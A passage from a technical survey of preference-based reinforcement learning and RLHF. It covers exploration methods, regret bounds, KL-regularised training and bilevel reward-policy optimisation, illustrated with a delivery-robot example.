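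Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no gain from actively selecting comparisons for language models. They used online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons of its own responses without a separate reward model. Other AI models judged the comparisons. The study covered four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, tested on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Active selection did not consistently improve how often the trained model's responses won, and each round took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

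They suggest two reasons. A language model has already learned so much in its original training that it needs only a small adjustment, and its own responses vary enough for a random pair to be informative. Wilson and colleagues had explained their bicycle results similarly.

Active selection did help one small model, Gemma-2B, in the harmlessness tests. With random pairs, some runs collapsed and average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges, whereas accuracy hardly changed with active selection.

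Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule. It picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the *largest* difference in the model's implied reward. The second step is close to the opposite of looking for pairs with an uncertain answer, so selecting by information gain or ensemble disagreement might have given a different result.

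## How should the policy explore while the preferences are still uncertain?

Most query rules pick from behaviour that the agent has already produced or can simulate. A robot that has to physically drive every route must also *explore*, which means taking actions that look slightly worse now because the results may be informative.

The robot is usually unsure how the environment responds, such as how often a level crossing is closed, and what the customer wants. Every trip teaches it about the streets, even if nobody answers a question. The customer's answer is only about the difference between two trips. The robot can therefore know a town thoroughly and still not know whether its customer cares about speed.

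### Three ways to act on an uncertain estimate

Suppose again that the customer's weights on speed and smoothness are either (3, 1) or (1, 3), with equal probability. In each round, the robot drives two routes and the customer compares them.

The simplest approach is to act on the average estimate. The average weights are (2, 2), which give A and C 2.4 points each and B 2.6, so the robot drives B both times. Comparing B with itself gives no information, so the estimate stays at (2, 2) and the robot drives B forever. But B isn't the best route for either kind of customer, since A is worth 0.7 points more to one and C is worth 0.5 points more to the other.

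*Optimism* scores each option by the highest value that is still plausible. A and C could each be worth 3.2 points but B at most 2.7, so the robot drives A and C. If an option turns out to be worse than hoped, the answers lower its highest plausible value, and the robot stops choosing it.

*Posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, draws one set of weights from the posterior and acts as if it were correct. The robot drives A if it draws (3, 1) and C if it draws (1, 3), so it never drives B. When two independent draws differ, which happens half the time, the customer compares A with C, the pair with the highest information gain.

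| First round | Routes driven | Expected information (bits) | Expected shortfall per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | B and B | 0 | 0.6 |
| Optimism | A and C | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Posterior sampling | A and C half the time, otherwise A twice or C twice | 0.17 | 0.8 |

At first, posterior sampling falls short by 0.2 points more per trip than B does. Once the customer has picked A over C, the probability of (3, 1) is 83%. The expected shortfall of posterior sampling then drops to 0.45 points, while B's is now 0.67. As the posterior narrows, the draws agree more often and the exploration fades on its own.

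### Sampling the environment and the person together

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied posterior sampling to both unknowns. They had in mind tasks such as clinical trials, where trying something out is as expensive as asking about it. One round of their method goes like this:

1. Draw a model of the environment from its posterior, and draw a reward for every combination of state and action.
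2. Compute the policy that would be best if both draws were correct.
3. Repeat the first two steps with fresh draws to get a second policy.
4. Run each policy for $h$ steps and ask the person which trajectory is better.
5. Update the environment model by counting the transitions that occurred, and update the posterior over rewards using the answer.

The last step is the hardest, because the program has to spread one answer over every state and action in two whole trajectories. Let $x_i$ be the difference in how often the two trajectories in round $i$ visited each combination of state and action, and let $y_i$ be $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ depending on the answer. The program fits the rewards by Bayesian linear regression:

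$$\hat r=M^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad M=I+\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$$

It then draws rewards from a normal distribution with mean $\hat r$ and a covariance proportional to $M^{-1}$. The matrix $M$ grows in the directions that past comparisons have covered, so the draws vary little there and a lot elsewhere.

This avoids the zero weights that Akrour and colleagues' method gave to undiscovered states in RiverSwim. Here the rewards of those states remain uncertain, so a draw eventually makes one of them look valuable, and the policy heads towards it. The proof that the method eventually finds the best policy depends on this exploration. However, if both trajectories visit a state equally often, it cancels out of $x_i$, and the answer provides no information about its reward.

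Novoseller and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers on a six-state RiverSwim, on randomly generated environments and on mountain car. It clearly outperformed an earlier method that explored by taking random actions, and it was competitive with posterior sampling that observed the numerical rewards. On RiverSwim, most versions did better with slightly noisy answers than with almost error-free ones, because the almost error-free answers made it harder for the agent to abandon a mediocre policy that earns a small, easy reward.

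### What the regret bounds guarantee

In this literature, *regret* is how far the policy falls short of the best one, summed over every trajectory the agent runs during learning. If regret grows in proportion to the number of trajectories, the agent isn't improving. If it grows with the square root of that number, running four times as many trajectories only doubles the regret, so the average regret per trajectory halves.

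Novoseller and colleagues proved that their method's expected regret after $T$ steps eventually grows no faster than

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The argument uses an *information ratio*, which is the squared expected loss in a round divided by the information gained about the best policy. They show that in the long run this ratio is at most $SA/2$, so the agent can only lose a lot in a round if it also learns a lot. The amount left to learn is limited. There are at most $A^{Sh}$ deterministic policies, so identifying the best one takes at most $Sh\log A$ units of information. Over $N$ rounds, one of the two policies loses at most

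$$\sqrt{\tfrac{SA}{2}\cdot Sh\log A\cdot N}=S\sqrt{\tfrac{AT\log A}{2}},\qquad T=Nh$$

Counting both policies doubles this.

The theorem requires the probability of preferring one trajectory over another to rise linearly with the difference in their returns, instead of following the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. It is also asymptotic, so it doesn't give the number of rounds after which the bound holds.

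Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, used optimism to get a bound that holds after any number of rounds and doesn't depend on the number of states. They measure regret in choice probabilities:

$$\text{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(P(\pi^*\succ\pi_{k,i})-\tfrac12\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of rounds, $\pi_{k,1}$ and $\pi_{k,2}$ are the policies run in round $k$, and $P$ is the probability that the person prefers the trajectory from $\pi^*$. The analysis assumes that some policy $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every other policy, but it doesn't assume a reward function. For a customer with weights (3, 1), the measure is $2\times(0.67-0.5)=0.34$ for driving B twice and 0.33 for driving A and C, so the informative pair, A and C, is no worse.

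In each round, the algorithm fits the environment and the preferences by least squares. A model counts as plausible if its predictions on past data are close to those of the fitted model. The algorithm keeps every policy that might still be the best given this uncertainty, and runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain. In the delivery example, it keeps B because B beats A under one set of weights and C under the other, but the robot drives A and C.

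With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{d_{\text{env}}\,HK\log(N_{\text{env}}/\delta)}+\sqrt{d_{\text{pref}}\,K\log(N_{\text{pref}}/\delta)}\Big)$$

The first term comes from learning the environment, and the second comes from learning the person's preferences. $H$ is the number of steps per trajectory, and each $N$ is the number of meaningfully different candidate models. Each $d$ is an *eluder dimension*, roughly the length of the longest series of observations in which, at every point, two candidate models can agree closely on all the earlier observations but disagree on the next one. For preferences that are linear in a set of features, this dimension is about the number of features. The symbol $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

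Chen and colleagues also proved that, for linear models, no algorithm can improve on the growth with $\sqrt K$ or with the number of features. If the person compares every pair among $n$ trajectories in each round, the second term shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$ for the same amount of driving.

The bound assumes that the true environment and the true preferences are among the candidates. The algorithm has to compare every pair of policies, including policies that depend on everything that has happened so far. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally inefficient and leave a practical version to future work.

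### Starting from old comparisons

A company often has preference comparisons before its robot starts work. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses them to form the prior for posterior sampling. Its method, PSPL, runs almost the same loop as dueling posterior sampling. Each round, it draws two samples from the posterior, runs a trajectory for each, and gets one answer about which trajectory is preferred. At the end, it outputs the best policy for the most probable parameters.

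Some methods minimize only *simple regret*, which is how far the final policy falls short of the optimal one. Bad behaviour during training doesn't count, so the agent can explore freely. This objective suits a language model in training better than a robot that is already delivering parcels.

The old answers may come from someone who doesn't share or fully know the customer's preferences. Agnihotri and colleagues describe this rater by

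$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\beta\,\langle\phi(\tau_1)-\phi(\tau_2),\vartheta\rangle\big),\qquad \vartheta\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\,I/\lambda^2)$$

where $\phi$ gives a trajectory's features, $\theta$ is the true weight vector and $\vartheta$ is the rater's idea of it. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ measures how consistently the rater applies this idea, and $\lambda$ measures how close the idea is to the truth. A rater with a high $\beta$ and a low $\lambda$ is consistently wrong. Asking such a rater again would help determine $\vartheta$, but not how far it is from $\theta$.

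With $K$ online rounds, the simple regret is at most of order $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K}$ times a factor that shrinks exponentially as the offline data grow, and shrinks faster if the rater makes fewer mistakes. Agnihotri and colleagues say that poor coverage of the environment weakens the guarantee, but this factor depends only on the number of comparisons and the rater's error rate. A thousand comparisons of nearly identical trips would count as much as a thousand varied ones, so the factor probably overstates how much offline data can help.

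The exact posterior is hard to compute, so the practical version repeatedly refits the model with random changes. For each draw, the program keeps each online answer with probability 0.75 and each offline answer with probability 0.6, adds noise to the prior, and finds the best fit. The spread of these fits approximates the posterior.

On RiverSwim and mountain car, with simulated raters, PSPL had lower regret than dueling posterior sampling and an optimistic method, though the optimistic method received no offline data. More offline answers and better raters both helped. PSPL also reached higher rewards than dueling posterior sampling in an image generation test that used a public dataset of human choices between pairs of images. The method needs values for $\beta$ and $\lambda$, which a company would have to estimate. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025)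 also describes a version for single choices instead of trajectories, which combines feedback from raters of different competence.

### A bonus for disagreement

For neural networks, a common shortcut is to add an *exploration bonus* to the reward. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward networks on the same answers and give the agent

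$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a)=\text{mean}(s,a)+b_t\cdot\text{std}(s,a),\qquad b_t=b_0(1-\rho)^t$$

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the three predictions. The weight $b_t$ decays at a rate $\rho$, so the agent gradually relies on the mean alone. Christiano and colleagues had used the same disagreement between predictions to choose among clips the agent had already recorded. Here it leads the agent to try behaviour that nobody has judged yet.

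If the delivery robot had two reward models, one for each set of weights, the standard deviation would be 0.8 for A and C and 0.1 for B. B starts with a lead of 0.2 points, so the robot would drive A or C whenever $b_t$ is above about 0.29.

Liang and colleagues added the bonus to PEBBLE and tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks with an error-free simulated teacher. With 5,000 answers, average success over five runs rose from 94% to 99% at opening a drawer, from 80% to 90% at sweeping an object into place, and from 66% to 80% at unlocking a door. The door-unlocking results varied by about 40 percentage points between runs, so that gain could easily be luck.

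The bonus also led to faster learning than three alternatives that rewarded unfamiliar states or movements the agent could not predict. A robot arm can reach many unfamiliar positions that have nothing to do with the task. Disagreement between reward models is more likely to involve something that affects the person's choice, although three networks can also make the same wrong prediction.

### When the policy has to stay close to a reference model

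In language models, a prompt is the situation and a whole response is a single action, so there is no environment to learn. But training usually ties the policy to a *reference model*, the language model as it was before preference training, by maximising

$$J(\pi,r)=\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi_r(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/c}$$

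A large $c$ keeps the policy close to the reference model. The solution always gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce, so it is unclear whether further exploration is necessary.

Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy picks each route a third of the time, and the robot acts on the average estimate. With $c=1$, it drives A on 31% of trips, B on 38% and C on 31%, so nearly one round in five compares A with C, and the robot is no longer stuck. With $c=0.02$, it takes a route other than B on fewer than one in 10,000 trips. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, worked best with $c$ between about 0.01 and 0.02.

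*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proved that acting on the current best estimate is enough in theory. The algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model, refits the estimate, and moves to the best policy for it. Its regret after $T$ comparisons grows only as $\log T$, much more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

Tying the policy to the reference model helps in two ways. First, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate policy gives each response a probability within a factor of $e^{1/c}$ of the reference model's, so the data cover everything the best policy might do. Second, the policy changes smoothly with the reward and $J$ is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the reward lowers $J$ by an amount proportional to the error's square. The error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt t$, so the loss in each round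 shrinks roughly as $1/t$, and the total loss grows roughly as $\log t$.

Regret here is measured against the best policy for $J$, which may be far from the policy the person would like best. The bound also contains the factor $e^{1/c}$, which is about $5\times10^{21}$ at $c=0.02$, the value used for InstructGPT, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful there.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the bound, though their version for numerical rewards gains a factor of $e^{2/c}$. They also extended the result to comparisons. They found that acting on the estimate has a better guarantee than explicit optimism when $c$ is large, but a worse one when $c$ is small. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) shows that any penalty with enough curvature, not just the KL divergence, gives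 the fast rate, provided that the features of the responses are varied enough. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives conditions under which the total regret never exceeds a fixed limit, however long learning continues.

### When an optimistic bonus isn't optimistic

With a small $c$, a bonus therefore looks worthwhile. The usual one changes how the program fits the reward model:

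$$r_t=\arg\min_r\Big[\mathcal L(r)-\kappa\max_\pi J(\pi,r)\Big]$$

$\mathcal L$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and $\kappa$ is the weight of the bonus. Among reward functions that fit the answers about equally well, the bonus is meant to favour the one under which the best policy would score highest.

Li, Oh and Li (2025) proved in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this bonus has no effect on the policy when the penalty is the KL divergence. Adding a constant to every reward raises the best attainable value but doesn't change any choice probability, so the program can increase the bonus by any amount without changing the policy. With some other penalties, the bonus is harmful because it pulls the policy back towards responses the reference model already favours.

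They propose that a bonus should push hardest towards the responses that past policies have sampled least, and they use the reference model as a stand-in for those policies. The simplest version of their *general exploratory bonus* under the KL penalty is

$$-\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\pi(y)\big]$$

If the reference policy drives B on 80% of trips and A and C on 10% each, this pushes B's probability down eight times as hard as A's or C's. In practice, the program applies the bonus only to responses that lost their comparison, so it doesn't push down the winners' probabilities.

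Li and colleagues tested three versions on two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A reward model judged the responses in place of people. For the KL penalty, the table shows how often the trained model's responses beat the original model's. SELM, XPO and VPO are earlier methods with optimistic bonuses, and they avoid the problem in the formula by using approximations or extra terms.

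| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus (DPO) | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Bonus exactly as in the formula | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| General exploratory bonus (three versions) | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The second row matches the first, as the proof predicts. The corrected bonus gained one to three points, and the variety of wording in the responses hardly changed. The gains were larger on mathematics, where Li and colleagues trained a third model only on problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a competition for school students, the share with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 23% to 28–29%. A program checked those answers, so there was no human preference to learn. The experiment shows that the bonus helps find rare good responses, which is only part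 of the problem. A response may be rare because nobody has considered it or because it is nonsense, and the bonus doesn't distinguish between the two.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found a separate problem with how the methods choose which responses to compare. VPO settles the unknown constant by measuring rewards relative to a fixed *calibration policy*, and it draws both responses from the current policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, a good one worth 1 point and two bad ones worth 0, and the calibration policy mostly gives the good one. If the first comparison is between the two bad responses, the data don't rule out that both are far better than the good one, so an optimistic method assigns them the highest values. The policy then almost never gives the good response, and nearly all later comparisons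 are between the bad ones, which cannot correct the error.

With a probability of at least 16%, the policy's $J$ stays at least 0.5 below its best value for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/c}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If $r_{\max}/c$ is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

XPO and SELM compare the current policy with the reference model, which avoids this trap but creates another. If the reference model nearly always gives a terrible response, every new response beats it, and the answers never show which of the new responses is better. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the *previous* policy, which improves over time, and they also use the latest policy for calibration. Their regret grows as

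$$T^{(c+1)/(c+2)}$$

The exponent is 1/2 at $c=0$ and 2/3 at $c=1$. These rates are slower than the best earlier ones, but the bound no longer contains a factor that grows exponentially with $r_{\max}/c$. The paper suggests that any method has to make this tradeoff. The theorem covers a small set of responses to a single prompt, and the paper has no experiments.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) pairs current and previous policies in the same way, but with a wider family of penalties. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids exponential factors in another way, by measuring regret in choice probabilities, as Chen and colleagues did.

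### How far the bounds apply to neural networks and people

For neural networks, the bounds are too loose to predict how many answers a program will need. Even without the eluder dimension, the bound on regret grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. A reward network with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. Such a bound is no use until the person has answered billions of questions, whereas Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with 900 answers. The theorems also assume that the program always finds the best fit and the best policy, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

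All these bounds make equally strong assumptions about people, namely that their preferences are fixed and that their true choice rule is among the candidates. But even the best rule that Knox and colleagues tested predicted people's answers poorly, and people's standards drift during training. For the customer who mostly minds noise, posterior sampling over speed and smoothness will still narrow down to one pair of weights, and the robot will then stop exploring even though its model leaves out noise.

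The theory is more useful for identifying designs that fail, because a method that gets stuck with three responses and an ideal customer is unlikely to be reliable in harder cases. It gives good reasons not to compare a policy only with itself when its responses hardly vary, or only with a fixed reference model that always loses. It is still unclear whether exploration bonuses save real people any effort, because programs or reward models answered the queries in the tests by Liang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Regret also leaves out the time people spend answering and counts every bad trajectory as a modest loss. A customer can put up with a few jerky deliveries while the robot learns, but one bad treatment in a clinical trial could seriously harm a patient.

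## Can reward learning and policy learning be solved as one optimisation problem?

The basic loop fits the reward model to a fixed list of answers, even though the reward also shapes the policy that produces the clips. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes the fitting objective wrong. They account for the reward's effect on the clips by combining reward learning and policy learning into a *bilevel* problem, an optimisation problem that contains the solution of another. Economists use the same structure to model a government that sets a tax rate knowing that households will adjust how much they work.

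### Two levels

Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the expected return of the policy $\pi_\phi$ under the reward parameters $\theta$. The problem is

$$\max_\theta\ L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\tau_1,\tau_2\sim\pi_{\phi^*(\theta)}}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid\tau_1,\tau_2)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\max_\phi J(\theta,\phi)$$

where $y$ is the person's answer and $P_\theta$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of that answer. The lower level finds the best policy for a given reward. The upper level runs this policy twice and measures how well the reward model predicts which of the two trajectories the person prefers. The likelihood is the same as in ordinary fitting, but the trajectories now depend on $\theta$.

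### The term that alternation leaves out

Since $\theta$ affects both the prediction and the trajectories, the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla L=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid\tau_1,\tau_2)\big]+\mathbb E\Big[\log P_\theta(y\mid\tau_1,\tau_2)\sum_{i=1}^{2}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\phi^*(\theta)}(\tau_i)\Big]$$

Here $\log\pi(\tau)$ is the sum of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the steps of a trajectory. The probabilities of the environment's responses do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out.

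The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry gradient. Methods that alternate between reward learning and policy learning, such as PEBBLE, use only this term. The second term accounts for the reward's effect on the policy. It changes the reward so that the policy produces more trajectories on which the model predicts the human's answer well.

To compute the second term, the program has to know how the best policy moves when the reward changes. At the best policy, the slope of the return is zero, so $\nabla_\phi J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))=0$. This is true for every $\theta$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\theta$ is also zero:

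$$\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J+\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}J\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=0\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}J\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J$$

This is *implicit differentiation*, which works without a formula for $\phi^*$. Suppose a robot chooses only its speed $\phi$, and its predicted return is $\theta\phi-2\phi^2$. The second derivative with respect to $\phi$ is −4 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the best speed rises by 1/4 for each unit increase in $\theta$. Solving directly gives $\phi^*=\theta/4$, which has the same slope.

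With a single policy parameter, computing the inverse is a division. With $d$ parameters, the program has to invert a $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives, the *Hessian*. For a policy network with a million weights, that matrix has a trillion entries and takes about 4 terabytes at 32-bit precision. The program also has to estimate the matrix from a limited number of trajectories.

### What PARL proved and tested

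Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, A-PARL, takes several policy steps for each reward step and uses the resulting policy in place of the exact best one. They proved that the average squared gradient of $L$ over $T$ reward updates is at most a constant divided by $T$. The algorithm therefore approaches a point where $L$ is flat, but this need not be the highest point.

The theorem assumes that the lower level has a unique best solution, that its Hessian has no eigenvalues near zero, and that the return satisfies the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz* condition, under which the slope can be small only where the return is close to its maximum. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability, can satisfy these assumptions. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, counter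 that the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition fails for common kinds of policy. Uniqueness can also fail in very simple cases. If a softmax policy has one score for each of three routes, adding the same number to all three leaves the policy unchanged, so many parameter settings are equally good and the Hessian has no inverse.

The theorem also assumes that every term of the gradient is known exactly. $T$ therefore counts updates, and the theorem does not show how many questions a person would have to answer.

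In the experiments, a simulated teacher compared clips of a two-legged walker and of a robot arm opening a door or pressing a button. Averaged over five runs per task, A-PARL came close to an agent trained on the true reward. It needed up to 63% fewer samples than two earlier methods, PEBBLE and SURF, a version of PEBBLE that adds altered clips and labels generated by the reward model. The researchers limited these additions and acknowledge that SURF could do much better with more of them. They also used first-order approximations of their gradient, so the experiments did not test the exact formula.

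### Easy comparisons

A problem with the upper level follows from the formula itself. Even a perfect model cannot reliably predict answers that are close to a coin toss. If people choose one clip over another 95% of the time, the perfect model's expected log-probability is

$$0.95\log 0.95+0.05\log 0.05=-0.20$$

in natural-log units, or nats. For a pair that people decide 55 to 45, it is −0.69. In general, if $p$ is the true distribution of answers to a question, the expected score splits into two parts:

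$$\mathbb E_y[\log P_\theta]=-H(p)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the person is on that pair, and the KL divergence measures the model's error. When the pairs are fixed, a program can raise the score only by reducing the error. In the bilevel problem, $\theta$ also determines which pairs the policy produces, so the score can rise because the comparisons have become easier, even if neither the model nor the policy has improved.

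Suppose the delivery robot can drive only routes A and C, and A is worth 1.6 points more to the customer, so the customer prefers A to C 83% of the time. The robot chooses each route with probability proportional to $e^{r/c}$, a softmax rule that many bilevel methods use. It makes two independent trips, and the customer compares them. With unlimited answers, $L$ depends on the learned gap between the routes as follows.

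| $c$ | Learned gap between A and C | Trips on route A | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 (the true gap) | 83% | −0.626 |
| 1 | 1.0 (the gap with the highest $L$) | 73% | −0.610 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 (the true gap) | over 99.9% | −0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 (the gap with the highest $L$) | 81% | −0.667 |

In both cases, the reward with the highest $L$ is wrong and leads to worse driving. If both trips use A, the customer can only guess between them, and that pair scores −0.69. The robot has to drive C some of the time to produce an easy comparison. Alternation avoids this problem because, as long as some pairs contain both routes, the best fit to the answers is 1.6, however often such pairs occur.

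This argument is a deduction from the formula. The PARL experiments showed that A-PARL improved the true return, but they did not test whether the comparisons became easier, so the size of the effect on a real robot is unknown.

### Learning and steering

*Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the data they are meant to predict. For example, a forecast of light traffic on a road can attract drivers and make the road busy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as two repeating steps, in which a program optimises the model and the model's use then shifts the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write the expected loss of a new model $\theta$ as

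$$\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))=\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta'))+\big[\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))-\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta'))\big]$$

where $\mathcal D(\theta')$ is the data that the current model $\theta'$ produces. They call lowering the first part *learning* and lowering the second part *steering*. Their concern is platforms, which can learn what people like or push them towards behaviour that suits the platform better. With learned rewards, a shift towards easy comparisons is a form of steering.

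They also distinguish two kinds of solution. A *stable* model is the best fit to the data it produces, and an *optimal* model has the lowest loss when its steering of that data is also counted. Alternation searches for a stable model, and PARL searches for an optimal one. If the customer really follows the Bradley–Terry model, their true reward is stable because no other reward fits the answers better on any set of clips, but the table shows that it isn't necessarily optimal.

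But a wrong reward can be stable too. The robot that acted on its average estimate compared route B with itself forever, so no answer could correct its estimate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. The second term of the gradient might help, because it favours pairs that differ. The exploration methods described earlier also favour such pairs, but they don't change which reward counts as the best fit.

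Alternation is also not guaranteed to converge. Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss function has enough curvature and the data don't change too much when the model changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies this result to repeated rounds of RLHF and finds that the second condition generally fails, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the policy. In the original delivery example, raising the weight on speed from 0.55 to 0.56 switches the best route from B to A.

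### One level for language models

For a language model tied to a reference model, the lower level already has a known solution, $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/c}$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, solve this for the reward, as DPO does:

$$r(x,y)=c\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Substituting this reward into the upper level leaves one problem with only the policy to find:

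$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{y^+,\,y^-\sim\pi}\,[F],\qquad F=\log\sigma\!\left(c\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-c\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the response that wins the comparison and $y^-$ is the one that loses. The gradient needs no Hessian. One part is the usual DPO gradient, and the other is

$$\mathbb E\big[F\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)\big]$$

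Ding and colleagues interpret this second part as encouraging exploration, because $F$ is highest when the two responses are "as diverse as possible". But this part treats the winner and the loser alike, raising the probability of both when the pair is easier to predict than average. A model that occasionally wrote nonsense would produce many easy pairs, so only the DPO part keeps the policy from moving towards writing nonsense.

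They tested three versions, which add new labels or responses to an existing dataset. In the first, the model being trained judges pairs from the dataset. In the second, it also writes the responses. In the third, the model being trained writes the responses and a separate reward model judges them. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the winning one in the dataset. It also shows the average score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions for which GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers. The researchers measured the extra training time on a smaller model.

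| Method | Extra time over DPO | Win rate, Phi-3 | Win rate, Llama 3 | MT-Bench, Phi-3 | MT-Bench, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 31.3% | 34.0% | 8.26 | 8.10 |
| DPO on the dataset | – | 34.2% | 39.1% | 8.44 | 8.05 |
| Old responses, own labels | 12% | 40.9% | 36.4% | 8.15 | 8.08 |
| New responses, own labels | 86% | 46.7% | 50.4% | 8.55 | 8.33 |
| New responses, reward model's labels | 189% | 42.3% | 47.2% | 8.37 | 8.61 |

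Both versions with new responses had clearly higher win rates than DPO. However, this comparison used offline DPO, so much of the gain could have come from training on new responses, which online DPO also does. In the small model, the version that labels its own new responses became unstable when new data exceeded 30% of the mixture or the extra gradient's weight exceeded 0.4. This version also gets no new information about what people want, since the model labels the new responses itself.

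### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, use two levels for a different reason. Language models usually learn first from example responses that people have written, and a separate reward model then learns from comparisons. Their method fits one reward to both kinds of data:

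$$\max_\theta\ w_1\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log\sigma(R_\theta(\tau^+)-R_\theta(\tau^-))\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Its probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the demonstrations also help to determine the reward. The gradient of the first part is again simple. Up to a constant factor, it is

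$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla R_\theta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla R_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

which raises the reward of what people demonstrated and lowers the reward of what the policy currently does. The two balance once the policy's behaviour matches the demonstrations.

The comparisons come from a fixed dataset, so steering cannot make them easier, and they do not link the two levels on their own. Li and colleagues point out that setting $w_1$ to zero recovers the usual procedure of fitting a reward and then training a policy on it.

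To see how the two procedures differ, suppose the delivery customer has driven 1,000 trips, taking A on 600 and C on 400, and has picked A in eight out of ten comparisons. The usual procedure starts from a policy that copies the trips and adds the reward learned from the comparisons, which multiplies the odds from the two sources. The trips give A odds of 1.5 and the comparisons give it odds of 4, so the combined odds are 6 and the robot drives A 86% of the time. The joint fit pools the trips and comparisons, giving A a share of 608 out of 1,010, or 60%, so the ten comparisons no longer outweigh the 1,000 trips.

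Pooling the two kinds of data makes sense if both reflect the same preferences equally well. If the customer often drove C because A was hard to drive, the comparisons would be a better guide to what they want than their driving, and the joint fit would give the comparisons too little weight.

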